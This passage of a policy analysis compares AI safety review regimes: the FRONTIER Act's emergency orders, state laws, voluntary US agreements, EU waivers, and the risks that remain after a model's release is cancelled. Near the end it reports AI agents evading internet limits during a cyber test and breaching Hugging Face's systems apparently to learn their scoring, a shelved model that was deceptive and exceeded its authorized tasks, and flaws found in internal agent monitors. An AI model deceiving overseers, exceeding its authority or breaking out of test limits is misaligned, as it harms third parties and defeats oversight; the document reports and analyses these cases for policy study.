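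No official would have the power to excuse a very large developer from assessment. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, but the change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would not cancel duties that had already arisen. If federal officials chose not to enforce the rules, attorneys general in states that had opted into the scheme could sue for the same penalties, unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violation.

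The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The duty would start for very large developers one year after the first licence went to an IVO with spare capacity. If that licence came on the day the rules were due, that would be about 18 months after enactment. The duty would never start if no organisation qualified for a licence.

### The emergency order and its clock

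An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

A developer would struggle to avoid an order by selling the model or reorganising itself. The order would bind the company's affiliates, its successors, anyone it assigned its rights to, and anyone else who knew about the order and joined in the activity it had stopped. By default, it would also cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, models made by merging it with another, and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs.

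If a developer sold a suspended model to a start-up that used it to generate training data for a smaller model, the order would probably bind the start-up as an assignee, and it would cover the smaller model too. It would not automatically cover a model that the developer had trained on the same outputs a week before receiving the order, although the Secretary could add that model by name. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the assessment rules, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

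The Secretary would first issue a *provisional* order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a *final* order, with a written finding, before the provisional order expired. The timetable below assumes that the developer requests a hearing on the last possible day and that the Secretary uses nearly all the time available.

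| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the hearing, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed if there had been no final order |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it on a new finding |
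| 224 | A full 90-day renewal runs out, and the Secretary needs another new finding |

A provisional order can lapse before day 45. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the order ends seven days after the Secretary's decision, whatever the outcome. A developer that asked on day 2 and received a decision on day 20 would be free on day 27 unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then. In the slowest case, the seven days would run to day 47, so the 45-day limit would apply first.

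The Secretary could also lose the power to act by deciding too late. A final order requires a provisional order that is still in effect and, if the developer asked for a hearing, a decision on it. If the Secretary had not decided by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary could not issue a final order. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts were materially different.

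For example, suppose an IVO finds that an unreleased model gives serious help with making a pathogen, and the developer receives a provisional order on 1 March. If the order lapses on 15 April because the hearing overran, the Secretary can't use the same finding to issue another. A new test might supply new facts, but testing will be hard if the developer has withdrawn and is refusing access. The same problem seems to arise if officials miss the renewal date of a final order, since they would need a new provisional order before they could issue another final one.

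The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out measures such as the export directive on Fable 5 if the government used them for this reason. The limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the bar on reusing the same facts goes further than that purpose requires. Allowing a short extension when a hearing overran would protect developers almost as well, without leaving a dangerous model unrestricted because of a missed deadline.

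The public might not hear about a lapse directly. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, but would have to notify only congressional committees when an order lapsed.

### Gaps in the July text

A developer that never sells anything would escape most of the bill. The large and very large tiers both require high revenue as well as high spending. A laboratory that spent $12 billion of investors' money on training and kept every model in house would have no revenue, so unless it had a rich affiliate, it would belong to neither tier. It would owe incident reports and could receive an emergency order, but no IVO would examine it. The revenue test makes coverage depend partly on selling products, even though the sponsors meant the bill to cover internal use.

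The definition of *affiliate* makes this worse. The bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court might well interpret the clause more sensibly, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding "directly".

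The Secretary's power to suspend or restrict activities also omits storage, although the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model. This omission matters most when a developer withdraws a model completely. Suppose a developer has cancelled the launch, stopped using the model and kept the weights in storage, and a foreign intelligence service then comes close to stealing them. The Secretary would have no clear power to order stronger protection. A large developer's safety framework would have to cover the security of unreleased weights, and any theft would be a reportable incident, but the developer would report it only after it happened.

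The same omission could help a developer get out of an order. To renew one, the Secretary must find that development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent risk on the facts at that time. A developer that has stopped all three can argue that none remains to present a risk. The Secretary could reply that the developer would start again as soon as the order ended, much as courts reason about defendants who stop voluntarily. The bill's test for rescinding an order supports that reply because it depends on whether the activity would be dangerous if the Secretary lifted the order, but the renewal test doesn't have this wording.

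The section on IVOs has no rule for replacing one that the developer dismisses and no deadline for hiring another. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the government or hand over unfinished work. The developer and the IVO must keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years after the assessment is complete, so it is unclear whether they must keep notes from an unfinished one. The bill bars a large developer from tying its annual auditor's pay to the results, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

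The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

A review may have little effect on what a developer does, even if the developer can't end it. Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. An IVO could report that a model's catastrophic risks outweighed its benefits, and the developer could still release it the next day. The developer would have to describe its planned corrections and receive the IVO's opinion on them, but under the July text, regulations would determine when corrections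 are mandatory. Unless a catastrophe were imminent, the pressure on the developer would come mainly from publicity, since it must publish a redacted copy of each six-monthly report.

A developer could also falsely announce a withdrawal. The bill's main ban on false statements applies to the transparency report, which isn't required of a developer that never deploys the model. Lying to the government in a quarterly summary would still be a crime under general federal law, but a press release falsely saying that nobody was using the model would not break the bill's own rules. Employees would be most likely to know the truth. They could report a safety incident through a confidential channel open to the public, but the bill doesn't protect them from being fired for it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the lack of any way for whistleblowers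 to report violations of the scheme itself.

### What happens to the bill when this Congress ends

The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If the FRONTIER Act expires then, a reintroduced version would get a new number and start again in committee. Developers' duties would not change, because the bill never became law.

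Passage before then looks unlikely. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face breach, the Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to add language on containing models to the bill and vote on it in September. More generally, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

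Trahan's revised version may or may not keep the gaps in the July text. She promised in her news release about the outline, which Targeted News Service reproduced, that the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not published it by 29 November.

The new version will face a House with a new Democratic majority, which Lau and colleagues put at 259 seats to 173 or more. That leaves Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, in the minority. Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

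### State laws that already attach to the developer

California's SB 53, which is in force, is an example of the developer-based approach. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must send the state their quarterly summaries and publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

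SB 53 handles false withdrawals better than the FRONTIER Act's July text. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, wherever the developer makes them. A false announcement that a dangerous model was no longer in use could break that rule. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But its duties survive a withdrawal partly because they require so little of the developer. Nobody in the state government can use the law to test a model or order a developer to stop using one, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

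New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In July, Rep. Lori Trahan's office described both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related and named them as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause. That clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

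Preemption would make the federal bill's gaps more serious, because if an emergency order lapsed, a state could not fill the gap with its own outside-audit requirement. Trahan's November summary would instead make the clause a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A developer that left a federal review through one of the gaps might then still have to undergo a state review, if any state required one.

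### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would also keep outside evaluation going whether or not a developer releases a model. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who could stop the developer. Evaluators would examine the largest developers regularly, but only a federal judge could order a halt.

The coverage rule in Anthropic's draft is better suited to unreleased models, because a developer of very large models has to meet only one of two tests, revenue or research budget. A laboratory that spends billions on research and sells nothing would therefore be covered, although it would escape the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act. A covered developer could end its coverage only by falling below both thresholds.

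The weakness of relying on a judge is delay. The government would have to bring a case and persuade someone who is probably not a specialist, while the developer kept using the model. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order very quickly, sometimes without hearing from the developer, but an order issued without notice normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. It is hard to predict how readily judges would issue one based on disputed test results from an unreleased model. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, which is a reason to look carefully at a proposal that makes it harder to halt a developer.

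The argument for using a judge is that judges are independent. Sexton warns that future administrations could use a power over AI releases for reasons other than safety, and the President can't dismiss a federal judge for a ruling he dislikes. The FRONTIER Act offers a developer less protection at the start. The Secretary who issued a provisional order, or an officer the Secretary had chosen, would hold the hearing on it, and no court could review the order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims.

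The two bills therefore differ over what happens during the dispute. The FRONTIER Act would halt use of the model before a court considered the matter, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the developer keep using it until a judge ruled. When the developer says it has already withdrawn the model, there is a good argument for stopping first. A temporary ban would have little effect on a company that has really stopped using the model, so a developer that fights the ban gives officials a reason to check whether it has stopped.

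## The view that review should be voluntary or open to waiver by government

This view combines two independent claims. The first is that safety review works best when developers agree to it, in which case a developer that withdraws has broken no rule. The second is that even if review is compulsory, the government must be able to waive it in an emergency or for national security. US federal policy currently relies on developers' agreement, and the EU AI Act contains a narrow power to waive review.

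### Why some people prefer agreements

Speed is the most practical reason for voluntary review. Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, accepts that developers ship frontier models in months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act. A developer and the government can sign an agreement without waiting for Congress and rewrite it when the technology changes. But compulsory review can also be quick if it has a short deadline and enough staff. The proposed American AI Security Act would initially give the NSA 30 days, the same as the longest period in the government's voluntary framework.

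A better argument for voluntary review is that it encourages developers to be candid with testers. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and a user may later find a way around the refusal. A law could require developers to supply the same versions, and Warner's July bill would also require the weights. Forcing an engineer to tell a tester where she suspects the model is weak would be much harder. If every bad finding could lead to a fine, the company might have its lawyers answer the tester's questions instead of its engineers.

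Aviation combines voluntary reporting with mandatory oversight. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. But airlines and manufacturers can't opt out of certification or accident investigations. The example supports protecting people who volunteer information within a compulsory system, but not making the whole system voluntary.

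The third argument is that compulsory review would drive AI development to other countries. This fear shaped current US policy. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump pulled an earlier version of his June executive order amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), that draft had a 90-day review window, which the signed order cut to 30 days after industry pushback.

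A 90-day wait would be a serious burden for a company that releases a new model every few months, but that is mainly an objection to long reviews. A developer can't easily move its data centres and staff abroad, and moving would do little to help it avoid review while it still had American customers.

### What the US government asks developers to do

Three voluntary arrangements now cover much of the ground that a compulsory federal review would cover.

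| Arrangement | Status, December 2026 | What it asks | For how long | If a developer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force as an instruction to agencies; developers take part voluntarily | Government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The order sets no consequence |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Testing before and after release, and joint research | NIST has announced no fixed term | NIST has announced no penalty |
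| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary and legally unenforceable | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No end date | No legal penalty |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) selects models by severity but lets developers decide whether to submit them for review. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA determines whether a model above that threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies, and may then give the government access under confidentiality and security terms. Because the benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking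 but gave real help with making a pathogen.

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a covered model on 1 September because it plans to share the model with selected hospitals and banks on 1 October. On 12 September, after some worrying test results, the developer drops the plan. The order does not require the developer to keep access open or the government to finish testing. Officials would still have their findings from those 11 days, but the order would give them no power to act on them.

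The public might never learn that this had happened, because the threshold is classified and outsiders can't work out whether a withdrawn model was above it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the designation may also let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but still builds significant institutions. Congress could later require developers to use those institutions, so the order may make compulsory review easier to introduce. The order itself can't make review compulsory, because section 3(c) rules out using it for mandatory licensing.

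### CAISI's agreements and record

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government can take part.

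NIST reported that by that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the best evidence for voluntary review, because developers let the government examine the unreleased ones even though most of the release-based laws and bills would have given nobody a right to test them until a launch was near. The total doesn't show what happens when a developer expects a bad result, since NIST gives no figure for tests that developers refused or cut short.

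CAISI also has very little money. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. CAISI did forty evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements, or about 23 a year. Even if it did nothing else, either budget would allow less than $700,000 per evaluation. Making review compulsory without more funding would leave the same problem.

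The government can also weaken a voluntary review. In April, the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May, the Commerce Department took down its website's description of the three new agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd, a Republican, raised reports of the publication ban in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

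CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it has no permanent director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily check either prediction, and they can't tell whether a developer has let CAISI finish a test.

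### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on private checks instead of government testing. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor check whether the monitoring works, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. The Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

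The Accord is stronger than release-based review in one respect, because its controls apply "during training and deployment", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that cancels a launch is therefore still supposed to monitor the model. But companies can leave the Accord or never join. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting and didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI.

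The companies have at least accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. These dates will make it easier to see whether a company has fallen behind, if it reports its progress truthfully.

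A signatory that claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it might face a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. One that openly withdrew would probably face only political pressure, though that pressure can be considerable. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But a company can't look up what this warning would mean in practice, and a future administration may not care about it.

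### Anthropic's promise to pause

The argument for agreements depends on developers keeping their commitments even when doing so hurts their business. Anthropic is a useful test because it had made an unusually strong commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards for the model's capabilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

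Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose much of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic replaced the promise with a published roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models, which give outsiders more to examine than the promise did.

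Critics replied that reports can't replace a firm threshold. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable. But he worried that without a definite point at which the company must stop, danger could increase gradually without ever prompting alarm. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice while models are weak, so Anthropic gave up its promise just as it was becoming more likely to apply.

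The critics are right that Anthropic's policy change counts against relying on agreements, because the company released itself from its own promise, though it did so openly and explained why. California's SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, since it requires only that a developer publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators can weaken compulsory rules too, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but they have to do so in public, and the change applies to every company.

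Anthropic's reasoning is a good argument for compulsory rules. If pausing is too great a disadvantage because competitors won't join, a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. The argument is incomplete because foreign competitors would remain, but Anthropic most often competes with American companies. The competitive pressure that makes governments reluctant to require review also makes developers reluctant to stay in a voluntary one.

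### Why a government might need to waive a review

Suppose attackers are shutting down water utilities, and an AI model with a month left in its mandatory review turns out to be very good at finding the flaw they are using. Most people would want the utilities to have the model now, even though it might have undiscovered dangers. This situation is plausible, because the June order already tells agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to covered frontier models for cyber defence where appropriate.

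Another argument for a formal waiver power is that, without one, officials in an emergency may decline to enforce the review. That has the same effect as a waiver, but officials wouldn't have to give reasons or set an end date, and the company would have no assurance that the next administration would take the same approach.

Emergency waivers are dangerous because the models most useful in an emergency are often the ones that most need review. The government also has a conflict of interest when it wants to use a model itself. A defence department that needs a new cyber tool before a rival gets one has a strong reason to declare an emergency, and secrecy may prevent anyone from checking whether one exists.

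### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Article 46 of the AI Act is a derogation that temporarily permits the use of a system before its required review is complete. It is already law but has no practical effect yet, because the required reviews don't begin until December 2027. The permitted grounds are exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. They do not include commercial urgency or a developer's wish to stop cooperating.

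The *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act, decides after receiving a justified request. It may authorise only a specific system, and only within its own country. It must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The authority therefore excuses the provider from finishing the procedure first, but does not lower the standard the system must meet. This may be hard to apply in an emergency, because the derogation is needed mainly when there is too little time to check every requirement properly.

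Article 46 requires the provider to complete the assessment without undue delay but sets no maximum number of days. It allows permission only for a limited period while the assessment is under way, so if the provider abandoned the assessment, it would be hard to argue that the permission continued. In that respect, the article handles withdrawal better than the ordinary rules, which let a provider drop an assessment whenever it cancels a release.

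In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can act even faster by starting to use a system first and requesting authorisation during or after its use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. This is a reasonable remedy for a system that has matched faces in a crowd, although officers may still remember the names. It would work less well for a system that had already changed something in the outside world.

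Other governments can object to an authorisation. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states about each one, leaving out sensitive operational details of police work, and they have 15 calendar days to respond. If nobody objects, the law treats the authorisation as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation is unlawful or the finding of compliance unfounded, the Commission consults the country concerned, hears from the companies involved and decides. If it decides against the authorisation, the national authority must withdraw it. The public has no equivalent right to object.

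Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows exceptions only to Article 43, which covers high-risk *systems*, so it can't excuse the developer of a general-purpose model from its duties on systemic risk. Its strict conditions also don't apply to the national security uses for which governments are most likely to want an exception, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act altogether. That exclusion has no end date and no procedure for objections.

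### Emergency use authorisation for medicines

The United States has much more experience waiving review for medicines. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA allow doctors to use an unapproved drug, vaccine or test in an emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use, based on a formal determination about a health, military or domestic security threat. The FDA must then find that the product *may* be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

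The FDA's emergency authorisation requires weaker evidence than ordinary approval, whereas Article 46 of the EU AI Act keeps the substantive standard but allows a system to be used before its assessment is finished. The American approach better reflects what officials can know in a crisis. To make up for the weaker evidence, the FDA can limit who uses the product and require its maker to monitor side effects. It must also keep reviewing whether the authorisation is still justified.

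The FDA can revoke an authorisation if the product no longer meets the test. On 28 March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some COVID-19 patients. By 15 June it had concluded that the drug was unlikely to work and revoked the authorisation. The Secretary can also end the underlying declaration once the emergency is over or ordinary approval has made it unnecessary. The Secretary must give advance notice so that people have time to dispose of unapproved stock. A patient who has already started treatment can continue if the doctor thinks it necessary.

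However, the declarations have had no fixed end date since 2013, when Congress removed a rule that they expired after a year unless the Secretary renewed them. The COVID-19 declarations outlasted the public health emergency, which the government let expire in May 2023. The statute also leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court. The main protection is that the FDA must publish each authorisation and revocation with its reasons.

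The comparison with medicines fails because published model weights cannot be recalled. When the FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, doctors could stop prescribing the drug for COVID-19. If a government let a developer publish a model's weights during an emergency, people around the world could copy them, and ending the waiver would do almost nothing to stop them from using those copies.

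### The Fable 5 directive

In the closest American case involving AI, the government imposed a restriction and officials later lifted it at their discretion. The Commerce Department's export directive of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The company presumably did so because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality.

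The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Sexton says that officials gave no explanation for the decision. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards first, and the German broadcaster DW reports that the company was to cooperate with the government on a protocol. These accounts can all be true. If the new safeguards persuaded officials, the decision looks more like a clearance than a waiver. But without a published finding, outsiders cannot check whether the safeguards fixed the problem that had worried the government in June.

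Anthropic went 18 days without two of its main products, and other developers can't learn much from the case. If the technology site AllThings.How (2026) is right, the Commerce Secretary's letter didn't spell out the specific security concern, so a competitor with a similar weakness wouldn't know what to fix. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received very different treatment. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's relationship with the Department of War broke down. There may have been a good technical reason for the difference, but the government hadn't published a standard that outsiders could use to check.

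The case also weakens voluntary review. The officials who acted on the warning about Fable 5 hadn't taken part in its earlier safety evaluations, and Sexton writes that no systematic evaluation had found it riskier than other models. Cooperating with government testers therefore gave Anthropic little protection. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model might now hesitate to tell the government, which would reduce the candour that supporters of agreements value most.

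The public was no better off. If the models were dangerous on 12 June, people needed to know why they were safe on 1 July, and if they were never especially dangerous, the government had disrupted customers' work for nothing. The directive was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have bypassed the safeguards the same way a foreign one could. It reportedly didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally, either.

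Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would require officials to use the procedure it sets out against imminent catastrophic risks.

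### What makes a waiver bounded

In the water utilities case, a bounded waiver might work as follows. A law passed before the attack lists threats to essential services as a ground for a waiver. The utilities and the developer apply to an agency that doesn't want to use the model itself. The agency looks at the test results so far and decides that the benefits probably outweigh the risks. It then lets 20 named utilities use the model for 30 days while the reviewers continue testing. After that, the utilities lose access unless the agency makes a new decision. An open waiver would let an official excuse the model from review because they thought it was in the national interest, and no further decision would be needed.

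A short time limit is much safer on a waiver than on an emergency restriction. If officials are slow, a restriction can lapse, as the FRONTIER Act's orders could, and people may start using a dangerous model again. The public is better protected if officials are slow after granting a waiver, because the permission ends when the waiver lapses and the duty to finish the review remains.

The utilities should use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can switch it off, and nobody should publish the weights. Sexton similarly recommends that, in ordinary vetting, trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a new model first and officials' decisions be as reversible as possible. The agency should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help the attackers, and another body should be able to object within days, as the Commission can under Article 46. If the reasons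 have to stay secret, a court or a congressional committee could still see them.

An emergency can justify using a model before its review is complete, but it doesn't justify ending a review because the developer has cancelled the launch. That developer isn't asking for anyone to use the model, so there is no urgent need to weigh against the risk. The case is harder when the developer withdraws a model from the public but the government wants it for its own use. Officials could then waive the review to get the model sooner, and the developer would gladly agree. Under a bounded waiver, reviewers would keep testing that model too, with security clearances if necessary.

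## Whether withdrawing a model removes the danger

Cancelling a release almost eliminates the risk that members of the public will misuse a model. It does much less to prevent harm the model could cause while its developer still has it. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests run by the agents' developers. The choice between release-based and severity-based review therefore depends partly on which dangers remain after a cancellation and how serious they are.

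### What cancelling a release removes

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. It would probably have gone into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the cancellation kept it from a very large number of users.

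The risk of deliberate misuse depends heavily on how many people can use the model. As an invented example, suppose a service has 100 million users, and one person in a million would seriously try to use a model for a major attack. Releasing the model would give 100 such people access. If the developer cancelled the release and only its 5,000 employees had access, the expected number at the same rate would be 0.005, a 20,000-fold reduction. Even if employees were a hundred times more likely to misuse the model, the reduction would still be 200-fold.

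This is the best argument for the release-based view, and it works well for dangers that require a malicious user, such as help with making a pathogen. It works less well for a model that does something harmful while carrying out an ordinary task. That risk depends on what the developer gives the model access to and how much it runs the model, which can be a lot even with few users because one employee can start a thousand agents.

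After a cancellation, a model can still cause harm through six channels.

| Channel | How harm could happen | What cancelling the release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff run the model with wide access to the company's systems | Nothing by itself |
| Continued testing | The model acts on outside systems during a test | Nothing by itself; the developer may even test more, to find out what went wrong |
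| Access for selected partners | A partner misuses the model or lets someone else use it | Far fewer users, whom the developer can vet |
| Theft of stored weights | An outsider, an employee or another AI agent copies the model | Probably fewer copies to protect |
| Training a successor | A later model inherits dangerous abilities or faults | Nothing by itself |
| Sale | A buyer uses the model or releases it | The developer's decision doesn't bind the buyer |

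### Internal use

A model can be more dangerous inside a company than it would have been in public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let an internal model read private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. The faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would matter more there, because a model that can start training runs and then misreport what it did could cause more serious harm than a chatbot that exceeds its authority.

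A model that is unfit for release may still be acceptable to its developer for internal use. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wants development to be safe for both internal use and release. But she added that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, so they may have remained exposed to its faults, though the case doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

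Internal use is common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. Developers do take precautions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on its system card, notes that OpenAI had been using the model internally under controls similar to those for outside users.

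Outsiders have tested such precautions only briefly. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This too is evidence of exposure, since it does not show that an agent exploited any of them. A larger team would probably have found more.

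### Continued testing

The clearest evidence of harm comes from tests. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation got around limits on their internet access and compromised Hugging Face's live systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. Cancelling a release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing and involved no customer.

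Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A reviewer who relied on OpenAI's reports would therefore have heard nothing for at least a week after the attack ended.

METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues note that they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The breach is well established, since the victim disclosed it first, but the explanation for the attack is less certain.

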